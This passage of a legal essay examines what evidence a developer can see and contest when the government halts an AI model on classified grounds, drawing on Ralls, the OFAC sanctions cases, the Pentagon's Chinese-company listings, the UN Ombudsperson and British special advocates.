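*Ralls* is a less useful guide in an emergency. The government had three months between the notice and the President's order, which was ample time to disclose the unclassified file. A model that someone is using to attack a hospital network may have to go offline the same day. Due process can allow for this. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could contest the seizure afterwards. An agency can likewise halt a model first and disclose the evidence later, but urgency no longer excuses the delay once the model is offline and the agency has time to copy the unclassified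 papers.

Court-ordered disclosure would come too late to help the developer. Ralls got its file almost 26 months after the President's order, whereas the June controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days. For disclosure to be useful, the halt procedure itself would have to require it within days.

Even so, *Ralls* may help a company whose halt order ends before a court can rule. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a measure that the government has withdrawn, because there is nothing left to decide. President Obama had revoked the committee's amended interim order after eight weeks, but the appeals court revived Ralls's challenge to it because such orders typically end too quickly for full litigation and Ralls planned further purchases that might bring another one. The D.C. Circuit treats two years as a rough minimum for full litigation. Legion dropped its suit when the June controls ended,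 but a developer that regularly releases powerful models could argue that its case should continue because the developer reasonably expects another order.

### When almost everything is classified

A right to see the unclassified evidence helps a developer little when nearly all the evidence is classified. If a halt order rested on three intelligence reports and one newspaper article, the agency could hand over the article and claim to have complied with *Ralls*, although the developer would have learned nothing it couldn't already have read.

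The agency also influences how much evidence is classified. Executive Order 13526 offers some protection against abuse. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, so a secret report can contain paragraphs that the developer may read. Where practicable, they must also put a small amount of classified material in a separate annex or prepare a version with a lower classification. A developer should therefore ask for the unclassified portions of every document, not just for wholly unclassified documents.

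The *Ralls* rule does not entitle a developer to see a classified intelligence report, however badly the developer needs to answer it. But it may entitle the developer to see a held-out test that is confidential but not classified, even though disclosing the questions would ruin the test. A court could limit the damage with a protective order, for instance by letting an outside expert read the questions. An agency might instead be tempted to classify its tests, which would exempt them from the rule.

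Unless the government had some lawful ground for classifying Amazon's report on the jailbreak, Anthropic would have had a strong claim under *Ralls* to receive it in writing. It might have had no claim to intelligence about foreign users. In the committee's terms, Anthropic would then have learned about the vulnerability but not the threat. Its engineers could have fixed the fault, which is often what matters most, but the company could not have challenged the claim that a foreign military was trying to exploit it.

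Some courts hearing sanctions cases have gone further and required an unclassified summary when the open evidence was too limited. The *Ralls* court did not have to consider that remedy because Ralls had not yet received even the unclassified file.

### The classified filings in the TikTok cases

TikTok might have tested *Ralls* several years before its case reached the Supreme Court. According to the Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), President Trump in August 2020 ordered ByteDance, the app's parent company, to give up its American TikTok assets. ByteDance and TikTok challenged the order's constitutionality in the D.C. Circuit, which paused the case in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could review the matter and the parties could negotiate. The parties worked on a security agreement for two years but never completed it, and in 2024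 Congress passed the law that led to the Supreme Court case.

In that case, the Supreme Court left the government's classified filings aside in a one-sentence footnote that gave no reason. The Court did not decide whether courts may use secret evidence. A lawyer for TikTok users said the lower court had also agreed to decide without the filings, SAN reported.

The public record was enough partly because TikTok did not seriously dispute what data it collected. A draft of the failed security agreement listed typing patterns and users' contacts, among other data. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices gave substantial deference to Congress's contrary prediction and asked only whether it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. A company can therefore see all the evidence a court uses and still lose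 because the court defers to a forecast that the company has little chance of disproving.

A halt order based on a jailbreak would raise a different kind of dispute, because engineers can test whether the method works and whether other models can do the same thing. The developer needs the technical details to run those tests, and would still not have them if a judge decided to ignore the closed record.

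Justice Gorsuch went further than the footnote, writing in a separate opinion agreeing with the result that the justices had "no business considering the government's secret evidence here". He relied on *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which an engineer lost his security clearance, and then his job, because of statements by people he could not question. The Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. Congress has clearly authorised ex parte evidence in foreign-investment cases, so *Greene* would not settle the constitutional question there. Gorsuch called his observations tentative because he had only two weeks to consider the case, and no other justice joined his opinion.

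Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued in January 2025 after President Biden blocked their merger, alleging among other things that the review had denied them due process. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the merger with conditions in June. The case ended without a ruling on what the government should have told the companies, and *Ralls* appears to remain the leading decision on access to the record.

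### Can a summary give too much away?

The government's main objection to disclosing more is that even a short summary can reveal what it knows. In *CIA v. Sims*, a 1985 case about freedom-of-information requests, the Supreme Court accepted that a harmless-looking detail may help a foreign intelligence service when combined with other information. If an agency tells a developer that a foreign laboratory obtained the developer's weights in March, the laboratory may hear of it and look for whoever knew about the theft at that time. Refusing to give a summary can also reveal something if the agency normally provides them, because the refusal suggests that the case involves an especially sensitive source.

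The government's objection to disclosing a summary also depends on who would receive it. Ralls's owners were executives of a Chinese manufacturer, so a summary of intelligence about Chinese companies might have gone directly to one of the companies it described. An American developer is usually not the suspected adversary, and often shares the government's interest in keeping the foreign intelligence service out. The objection is therefore generally weaker when the recipient is such a developer, unless the suspect is one of its employees.

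The order may also reveal part of what a summary would. President Obama barred Ralls from transferring Sany equipment to anyone else for use at the sites. A careful reader could infer that officials were worried about the equipment as well as the ownership. Telling Ralls plainly that the turbines were a concern would have added little to what a foreign intelligence service could work out, but it would have helped Ralls propose a remedy.

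An agency can often describe a vulnerability without revealing how it learned of it. If it tells a developer that "a method of disguising requests gets past your classifier," engineers know where to look, and the wording would be the same whether the information came from a spy, a rival or a government test. "A foreign service has copied your weights" is much harder to disclose safely, because the secret may be that the government knows at all. In that case there may be no useful summary. The agency can still tell the developer what must change before the order can end, such as who may use the model or how the weights are stored. The developer couldn't use this to show that the report was false, but it would at least know how to get the model back online.

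## Challenging a designation built on a classified file: lessons from sanctions

The US Treasury often imposes sanctions based on evidence that it will not show to those it sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and organisations that it links to terrorism, drug trafficking or hostile governments, and considers their objections afterwards. Courts reviewing these decisions have sometimes gone further than *Ralls* and expected OFAC to give the affected party a gist, an unclassified summary of the secret case.

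### Blocking first and hearing later

OFAC's staff begin by assembling a file of evidence, which may include classified intelligence, police records and newspaper articles. A memorandum explains how the evidence fits the criteria in a statute or executive order. OFAC needs only "reason to believe" that a person meets those criteria, which is a lower standard than showing that the allegation is probably true.

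OFAC then adds the name to its public list and announces the designation, usually with a press release and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. From that moment banks must hold the person's money, and almost nobody in the United States may do business with them. The owner keeps title to the property but cannot use it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, OFAC can also block assets during an investigation, before it designates anyone. Judge Graber (2012), in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, thought that OFAC was almost certainly entitled to block assets without warning, because the owner could otherwise move them out of reach.

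The designated person can petition for removal under 31 C.F.R. § 501.807. The petition may argue that the evidence is too weak or that circumstances have changed, or offer a remedy such as reorganising a company. OFAC can ask questions and refuse a meeting. It must answer in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline. People may petition as often as they like, and some skip the petition and sue at once, as a 2020 court opinion reproduced in TBC Archives' *Gafur Rakhimov to challenge OFAC’s designation* noted.

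If the case reaches court, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(c) lets the government submit the classified evidence ex parte and in camera, so the judge sees it but the challenger does not. The provision does not provide for an unclassified summary or security-cleared counsel. It also creates no right to judicial review, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and the Constitution. The judge decides whether the designation is supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Because OFAC needs only "reason to believe" the allegation, a court can uphold a designation even if neither the agency nor the court has concluded that the allegation is probably true.

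### Three cases on notice, 2001 to 2010

The first important ruling concerned a different list, the one the State Department keeps of foreign terrorist organisations under a 1996 statute. The department had listed the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran as a single organisation. Both groups challenged the listing, and the D.C. Circuit (2001) ruled on it in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. Judge Garcia (2026) summarised the result in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, a later case about a Chinese company. Once the Secretary of State had tentatively decided to list the groups, she had to give them notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, as the court later required for Ralls. She had to do this before the listing, unless she could give a specific reason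 why early notice would harm security or foreign policy.

The classified evidence could stay secret. The groups could claim even these rights only because they had some presence in the United States. A foreign organisation with no property or presence there has no constitutional rights.

The judges admitted they had no reason to think the groups could have changed the secretary's mind. But they could not assume the groups would have failed, because she had given them no chance to try. The judges left the listings in place while she corrected the procedure. When the People's Mojahedin returned to court two years later, the D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected its challenge, finding that the secretary had now complied with the Constitution.

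In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to the Treasury. OFAC had frozen the assets of an American charity and later reopened the file to consider new evidence linking it to Hamas. According to Graber, OFAC gave the charity 31 days to respond, considered the reply and designated it again. The court accepted this procedure, although the charity never saw the classified evidence. The ruling let OFAC freeze assets first where money might disappear and strengthen its case afterward, as long as the charity could answer the new unclassified material.

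According to Georgetown Law's *People's Mojahedin Org. of Iran v. U.S. Department of State*, the People's Mojahedin petitioned for removal of its designation on 15 July 2008, citing a change in its circumstances. The State Department let the group submit evidence but showed it the unclassified file only after refusing the petition. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough.

According to a summary by the Charity and Security Network, the court also said that how far it deferred to the department's findings depended on whether the department had given the group a fair opportunity to respond to the unclassified record. An agency that wants a court to trust its findings therefore has its own reason to disclose what it can.

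The ruling again left the People's Mojahedin's listing in force while the State Department reconsidered. Judge Henderson (2010), in *People's Mojahedin Organization v. United States Department of State*, wrote separately that the classified part of the file gave the listing substantial support and that the statute allowed a court to rely on that part alone. The department removed the group in September 2012, two years after the ruling, when another court order had set a deadline.

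### Al Haramain: two violations and no relief

On 19 February 2004 OFAC froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity that ran prayer houses and distributed religious books. OFAC gave no reasons, but asked for a copy of a Koran that the charity had sent to prisoners. The charity guessed correctly that OFAC was worried about a donation of more than $150,000, meant for Chechnya, that the charity had passed to its Saudi namesake. It also guessed, wrongly, that OFAC was worried about its Korans.

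OFAC designated the charity that September and issued a press release that mentioned the Chechen money. The charity asked for reconsideration early in 2005, heard nothing, and sued in August 2007. In February 2008, four years after the freeze, OFAC designated it again and finally gave three reasons. It said that two founders, Aqeel Al-Aqil and Soliman Al-Buthe, each controlled the charity, and that the charity had supported al-Qaida as a branch of the worldwide Al Haramain network.

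Judge Graber, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that OFAC had violated due process in two ways. It had not given the charity a timely and complete statement of its reasons, and it had not tried to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. OFAC objected only that doing this for everyone on its list would be too much work, and did not argue that either step would endanger anyone. Graber replied that few designated people ever asked for such steps, and that OFAC had written a three-page summary in another charity's case.

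She did not require a gist or cleared counsel every time. Sometimes the subject itself is secret, and an agency may have a legitimate reason to keep a document even from a cleared lawyer. But the agency has to consider both options in each case, because otherwise "simple factual errors may go uncorrected" that the accused party could easily have explained.

The charity still lost. Courts normally don't correct an agency's procedural mistake if it was harmless, meaning the decision would have been the same without it. The trial judge had made OFAC prove harmlessness beyond a reasonable doubt. Graber moved the burden to the charity, which had to show that with fair treatment it "could have, and plausibly would have" undermined the designation. After reading the classified record, she and her colleagues were confident that nothing the charity could say about its ties to the wider network would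 have changed the outcome.

### What the right is worth

Reasonable arguments support this result. Sending a file back to an agency that is certain to decide the same way wastes time, and a person challenging an agency's decision in a civil case usually has to show that an error mattered. The charity also knew about the allegation of a Chechen donation and had already answered it at length.

The charity had to show how it would have answered evidence it still could not see. The judges who found the error harmless had read that evidence with nobody present to dispute it, and Graber had said that this makes mistakes likely. If the classified file contained a plausible but false report, the judges would have been just as confident.

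Better notice might have led Al-Buthe to leave the charity's board, which would have removed one of the three grounds. OFAC designated him on the same day as the charity, without telling either of them why. He later swore that he had thought the charity's reputation was damaging his, and that he would have left the board had he known that OFAC objected to the charity because of him. OFAC could fairly reply that he stayed on the board after the 2008 letter made this clear. Graber did not have to decide whether the error was harmless on this ground, because the finding about the Al Haramain network was enough by itself.

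An agency's decision is safer when it rests on several grounds. Judge Graber agreed with the trial judge that there was no evidence of Al-Aqil's involvement after he resigned in March 2003, so one of OFAC's three reasons was wrong, but the designation stood on the other two. If an agency gives three reasons for halting an AI system and the developer disproves the two it can see, the classified third may still be enough to sustain the order.

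The right to an unclassified summary helps later challengers more than the person who establishes it. The Department of Justice (2012) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, so it still binds federal trial courts in the West, including California, where Anthropic is based. An agency's lawyers can therefore warn officials that refusing to write a summary is unlawful. That warning is useful before an order is final, while officials can still change the procedure, but much less useful once a judge has read the file and found it convincing.

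A developer that sues over missing notice should also explain exactly what it would have submitted. After the June order, Anthropic could have pointed to its tests of other models, and a court could assess whether those results might have changed the decision. A developer that did not know what an intelligence report was about could not respond to it as specifically.

Graber also found that OFAC had violated the Fourth Amendment by seizing an American organisation's property without a warrant. She suggested that OFAC could freeze the assets in an emergency and apply for a warrant afterwards. A warrant hearing is also one-sided, but it puts the evidence before a judge near the start.

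### Fares v. Smith: asking for everything

By 2016 OFAC was writing summaries of the evidence it withheld, though not always promptly. On 5 May that year it designated the Panamanian businessman Abdul Waked Fares, his son, and their duty-free company as launderers of drug money. They asked for the file and received it in July with almost everything blacked out. They sued on 25 August. OFAC sent them a two-paragraph summary the next day and a summary several pages long in October.

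According to Judge Pillard's opinion in *Fares v. Smith* (2018), the summaries alleged that couriers flew suitcases of cash to the company's shops at Panama City's airport, and that the shops used false invoices to disguise the money. They also named two property developments, a bank, and a drug trafficker said to be a major client. This was enough for the businessmen to start a rebuttal. In March 2017 they gave OFAC an independent audit of specific transactions at some of the shops, which they could hardly have commissioned with only the blacked-out file to work from.

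In court, however, they ignored the summaries and insisted that OFAC either hand over the evidence, or at least identify its sources, or take them off the list. The D.C. Circuit refused. A gist can satisfy due process in some circumstances if it covers the "who, what, when and where" of the allegations, and no court facing such an all-or-nothing demand had ever granted it. Pillard pointed out several more modest requests that the businessmen had not made:

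- more detail about a particular allegation;
- a formal claim of privilege from the head of the agency, explaining what it withheld and why;
- a judge's private reading of the file, to check the blacked-out passages;
- access for cleared counsel.

She also noticed that OFAC had withheld the evidence as sensitive to law enforcement, not as classified. Such evidence might have deserved less protection, but the businessmen had told the court to treat the two the same. A developer could easily make that mistake with a held-out test or a rival's tip, so it should ask which legal ground covers each withheld passage before it concedes anything.

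Two years later, the D.C. Circuit (2020) considered the case of Joumaa, whom OFAC had linked to drug trafficking. It held that the unclassified record and sufficiently detailed summaries of the classified sections gave him all the process he could have been due. An equally detailed summary for an order about a jailbreak would identify the model version, the kind of request that got past its safeguards, the dates, and what the answers allowed a user to do.

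### Xiaomi and the later Pentagon listings

A judge can sometimes reject a designation just by reading the agency's stated reasons. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the same award and that investing in 5G and AI was becoming normal for consumer electronics makers. He provisionally blocked the listing on 12 March, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

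A more recent listing, of the Chinese drone maker DJI, has lasted longer. The Pentagon listed DJI in 2022 under a successor statute and has repeatedly renewed the listing. A trial judge upheld it in 2025, but Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, partly reversed that ruling in August 2026. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but in DJI's copy everything in that section except the heading was blacked out. The trial judge had not read the secret version and had upheld the finding by piecing together facts from other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers.

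Garcia held that courts may not do this. Under a long-standing rule from *SEC v. Chenery*, a judge must assess an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave, and the blacked-out reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers stressed. The trial judge may now read the classified report and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it. If an agency gives its reasons for a halt order only in the closed record, then under the same rule a judge can't uphold the order based on reasons in a press release, even if they are plausible.

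The appeals court was more favourable to the Pentagon on a second finding, that DJI knowingly received help from China's military planners. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article reported that such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not show it had received any. Garcia thought the inference reasonable and would not accept a bare denial from DJI's lawyers as a rebuttal. The outcome differed from Xiaomi's partly because recognition that brings money is stronger evidence of state support than an honour for a founder. But a company that wants to defeat such an inference should put financial accounts or sworn statements into the record.

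Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had listed the company in January 2024. In October, with a lawsuit pending, it withdrew the listing and immediately issued another on additional grounds, without first letting Hesai respond to the new evidence. Garcia held that this violated due process. The Pentagon had argued that a company with advance notice might hide its ownership or move assets into new firms, but it couldn't explain why Hesai, which already knew of the Pentagon's interest, would wait for a second warning to do so.

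The government also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have helped it. Garcia refused to require this. He wrote that a complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. This rule is much better for a company than the one in *Al Haramain*, though the facts also differed, since the Oregon charity had received some notice and Hesai had received none before the decision. A developer that can choose where to sue would therefore prefer to make this argument in Washington rather than California.

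DJI lost its due process claim because of how its lawyers argued it. A company claiming damage to its reputation must also show either a change in its legal status or near-exclusion from its trade. Hesai argued that its legal status had changed because listed companies cannot compete for certain federal contracts, and won. DJI argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe of a market leader. A developer under a halt order can also base its claim on its property, but one that is only on a restricted list would be better off following Hesai's argument.

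Neither ruling removed a company from the list. The court again left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, and the Pentagon had already put both companies on a new list in June 2026.

### The UN Ombudsperson

Anyone on the United Nations Security Council's ISIL (Islamic State) and al-Qaida sanctions list can ask an independent Ombudsperson for removal. The Council created the office in 2009, after European judges in the *Kadi* litigation had objected to sanctions that people could not effectively contest.

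The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence and depends on agreements with individual states for access to confidential material. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2021) describes how the Ombudsperson contacts the relevant states, does independent research and interviews petitioners and others. The Ombudsperson then discusses the allegations with the petitioner, as far as confidentiality allows, and reports to the Security Council committee that keeps the list.

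The Ombudsperson considers whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If she recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or one member refers the case to the full Security Council. By contrast, when an American court sends a case back to the agency, the listing stays in force until officials act.

The table compares the totals in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's 2021 report with those in its 2024 report, the latest full count.

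| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 2021 count | 88 | 65 | 23 | 74% |
| Between the two counts | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Total at the 2024 count | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70% |

The committee removed at least one more name, on 9 June 2025, after considering an Ombudsperson's report, according to a notice reproduced in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

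These figures show that many people stayed under sanctions until an independent person reviewed their cases, and that the committee then found insufficient reason to keep them there. This doesn't mean that 70% of listings were mistakes. People with strong cases are more likely to apply, so the petitioners may not be typical of the list. The Ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who supported al-Qaida in 2003 and broke with it in 2010 could succeed even if the original listing was right. And a government that refuses to share its best intelligence may lose a case it would otherwise have won.

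The refusals don't measure accuracy any better, since an innocent petitioner may fail to rebut an allegation that the Ombudsperson could describe only vaguely. The success rate may have fallen after 2021 because the weakest listings had already been removed, but fourteen decisions are too few to be sure. A reviewer of halt orders could learn more by recording separately whether the evidence was wrong from the start, whether the developer had since fixed the problem, and whether the agency would not share enough to justify the order.

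### Where the comparison with AI weakens

OFAC gives no warning because an account holder can move money in minutes. A developer can't hide a publicly sold model in the same way, and an American company would gain little by trying. Secrecy would sometimes be justified because foreign users who heard of a coming halt might rush to extract what they could from the model. More often, officials will skip notice because someone is already using the model to cause harm. After *Hesai*, a federal official should expect to explain why notice to this particular developer would have been dangerous, rather than cite national security in general.

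Sanctions cases can move even more slowly than *Ralls* did. The Oregon charity waited three years for an answer to its request for reconsideration. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a deadline for the agency's answer matters more for a halted model than for a frozen bank account.

Frozen money is usually still there when the freeze ends, but the business that owned it may have closed. Fares's lawyer said that OFAC had destroyed his client's company with the stroke of a pen. Restoring an AI model is technically just as easy as unfreezing money, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the day after the controls ended. Its customers' lost work and any contracts that went to rivals are harder to recover. Delay in halting a model can also do permanent harm. A government that is slow to freeze an account can still block the next payment, but it can't undo the theft of a model's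 weights.

Sanctions also hurt outsiders, but mostly those who deal with the designated person. Withdrawing a widely used model can interrupt the work of millions of people under no suspicion. In cases such as *Al Haramain*, the courts weighed only the designated party's interest against the government's. An outsider can occasionally bring its own claim. A community group in Oregon wanted to hold events with the Al Haramain charity, and Graber revived the group's free-speech challenge even though the charity stayed on the list. A customer such as Legion might have a similar claim, but it would know even less about the evidence than the developer would.

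A more practical way for OFAC to limit harm to outsiders is to license particular transactions with a designated person. Lutnick's letter of 26 June similarly let approved organisations use Mythos 5 while the wider restrictions continued. An agency could include such exceptions in a halt order from the first day, for instance for hospitals or network defenders, without revealing anything about its evidence.

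## How a court can test evidence the developer cannot see

When a developer challenges a halt order in an American court, the judge is usually the only person outside the government who can read the closed record. Courts in Britain, Canada and the European Union have tried several ways to let someone else argue about it. In a case about an AI system, much depends on whether the person who reads the evidence can still ask the developer's engineers what it means.

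### The judge reading alone

In ex parte review, the government gives the judge the closed record and explains it in writing or at a private hearing. The judge can call for more documents, question officials and compare the record with what the government has said in public. A careful judge will notice if an official cites a report that doesn't support the claim, but can't supply an innocent explanation that only the developer knows.

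The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007) that having a judge alone review secret evidence was not enough for people facing detention and deportation. Two ministers had signed a certificate calling Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan who lived in Montreal, a danger to national security. A judge then had to decide whether the certificate was reasonable, using evidence that neither Charkaoui nor his lawyer could see. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that the judges in such cases were independent, but objected that they could not be sure they had all the facts. In an ordinary trial, both parties bring the judge evidence, and in some countries an investigating judge gathers it. The Canadian judges had only one informed party and no real power to investigate.

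The court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament introduced special advocates. A halt order threatens a business rather than a person's liberty, so a court might accept a weaker safeguard, but the judge would be just as likely to miss facts as in a case about someone's liberty.

### The state secrets privilege

The American government can also ask a court to exclude secret evidence from a case by claiming the state secrets privilege. If the claim succeeds, neither side may use the evidence, whereas in ex parte review the judge may rely on it against the developer. The head of the department must make the claim formally after personally considering the matter, and the judge decides whether disclosure carries a reasonable danger to national security.

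The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows what can go wrong if the judge accepts the claim without reading the evidence. Three civilians died when a B-29 bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to release it, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. An appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details about the bomber might have been worth protecting at the time.

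If a halt order depends on secret evidence, excluding that evidence should leave the order without support. But the government may argue that the court cannot try the case fairly without the evidence and ask the judge to dismiss the suit. Because the developer brought the suit, dismissal would leave the order in force. A developer should therefore find out early whether the government wants the judge to read the evidence or exclude it.

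### Cleared counsel and the Egan case

Lawyers with security clearances can read the closed record, question officials about it in private and file a secret rebuttal. In the United States, defence lawyers regularly obtain clearances for criminal trials under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, and judges let cleared lawyers for Guantánamo detainees read evidence that their clients could not. But those cases concerned imprisonment, and judges rarely order the same access for a company challenging an agency.

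A large part of the reason is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (Blackmun, 1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a naval base because the Navy denied him a clearance, and he wanted the board that hears federal employees' appeals to examine the Navy's reasons. The Court held that the board had no authority to do so. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might betray a secret, and Blackmun thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess it. Courts normally presume that they can review an agency's decisions, but he wrote that this presumption "runs aground" on national security (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*).

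Officials often cite *Egan* for more than it decided. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a dispute over what Congress meant in a statute. Goldberg, in the Yale Law Journal, cites an argument that Congress could authorize courts to review clearance decisions. *Egan* also did not involve a lawyer who already held a clearance and needed to read one document for a lawsuit, although agencies can still argue in that situation that they alone decide who has a need to know.

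A lawyer's clearance also depends on the government the lawyer is opposing. Goldberg opens with President Trump's 2018 announcement that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and outspoken critic. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had acted for his opponents, and district judges struck down four of those orders. Even a lawyer who wins such a case may lose months of access, and a halt order could be over by then.

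A cleared lawyer who gains access to the evidence still represents the developer. The lawyer and the developer can discuss strategy and the open record, but the lawyer can't ask an engineer what a puzzling line in a withheld test log means.

### Special advocates under the 2013 Act

British courts used to treat secret evidence in ordinary civil cases much as American courts do under the state secrets privilege. If a judge accepted a claim of public interest immunity, neither side could use the evidence. The government complained that it therefore had to pay to settle cases it might have won. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to create a closed procedure for such cases and left the choice to Parliament, which passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013.

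Under the Act, a judge may allow a closed material procedure if a party would otherwise have to disclose relevant material that would damage national security, and the procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge can then rely on evidence that the excluded party never sees, though a special advocate can challenge it. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). Using the government's annual reports, he counted 54 applications. Judges granted most of them, and no judge used the remaining discretion to refuse an application that met the statutory conditions.

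The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, but the excluded party nearly always chooses who it will be. The two can talk freely until the government serves the closed material. After that, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to message the party, and the government sees the proposed message and may object. The party can still write to the advocate, who is allowed to do little more than acknowledge the letter.

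Lawyers have found some ways around the limits on talking to a party after reading closed material. If a party has two special advocates, one can delay reading the material and keep talking to the party. The court can also approve questions that point the party towards an issue without revealing the evidence. A separate team of government lawyers, outside the litigation, can clear harmless messages without involving the judge. An older Canadian procedure, which McLachlin discussed in *Charkaoui*, gave a review committee's cleared lawyers more freedom. They could question the affected person after reading the secret file, provided they didn't reveal any secret information.

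A special advocate is most useful when the documents contain the answer. The advocate can spot contradictions, cross-examine officials and argue that a passage is safe to disclose. Ouseley regarded arguing for disclosure as one of the advocate's most important functions, because each passage released gives the excluded party something to respond to.

Technical evidence is harder to test. Special advocates may call witnesses, but they told Ouseley that this power was "largely illusory". They had used it in only one case under the Act, to call experts. They also lacked the promised database of closed judgments, so government lawyers could rely on secret precedents unknown to them.

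### Complaints from the advocates

The special advocates have publicly criticised the system for years. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a joint submission that 33 of them made to Ouseley. The Law Gazette reported that 25 special advocates told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they would take no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects.

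Ouseley agreed that support for the advocates was a serious problem, especially in Northern Ireland, though he did not think most of the fears expressed in Parliament about the Act had come true. He made 20 recommendations, including better facilities and clearer rules on communication. The government replied in May 2024 that it was taking forward 16 of them, and maintained in the foreword to its response that closed procedures properly balance fair and open justice against national security. The Law Gazette reported critics' complaint that some of the government's promises were only declarations of intent. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, a leading special advocate, pointed out that the reply came almost six years after the date Parliament had set for a review.

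Reports to Parliament have also been slow. The annual report for the year to June 2022 took more than 18 months to appear, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, took about 12 months.

Better funding would not satisfy JUSTICE, a law reform charity that considers closed procedures inherently unfair. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers distinguishes the unfairness that is "hard-wired" into them from the further unfairness of failing to support the advocates, which a government could fix fairly cheaply.

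*Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) describes an incident in January 2026 that showed how much special advocates depend on the other side. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo prisoner, claims that British intelligence agencies supplied questions for interrogations in which he was tortured. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had worked on a similar claim by another prisoner. She used her papers from that case to argue successfully for wider disclosure in al-Libi's.

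The agencies wanted the papers back, and at 2:08 pm on 20 January a government security officer emailed Toney that staff would collect them that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out, and refused to let anyone remove her own notes. The officer had already left and did not see the reply. Soon after 3 pm, three government employees opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of them was on the legal team acting against al-Libi. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies had discussed reporting Toney to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

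Chamberlain found that the agencies had not acted for an improper purpose, that the entry was lawful because staff at Toney's chambers had opened the door, and that no lawyer on the other side had read the notes. But he saw no basis for suggesting that Toney had behaved improperly, and he called it "glaringly inappropriate" to send someone from the opposing legal team. The head of the government's legal service apologised for a "collective failure". The papers went back to Toney in February under a court order that the government accepted.

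Toney was effective partly because she could compare two secret cases. A special advocate who had worked on several halt orders might likewise notice that an agency had used a stricter threshold for one developer than for its rivals. But Chamberlain held that an advocate needs permission from the court or the government to use closed documents from one case in another.

### A compulsory gist

The European Court of Human Rights decided in 2009 that a special advocate may be of little use to a party who doesn't know the allegation. *A and others v. United Kingdom* concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The government had told some of them of quite specific allegations, such as meetings with named people on particular dates, and the court thought they could have answered these. For two others, the open evidence concerned raising or moving money, but the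 evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. The court held that these two men had not had a fair chance to reply.

Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling in *AF (No 3)* to control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. Lord Phillips said that a suspect must have enough information to give "effective instructions" about the allegations, but need not be told the sources or every detail. If the suspect is told only general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive, the hearing is unfair "however cogent" that evidence may be.

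Under *AF (No 3)*, strong secret evidence cannot make up for an inadequate gist. In the American case *Al Haramain*, by contrast, the judges excused the lack of a summary because the classified evidence convinced them.

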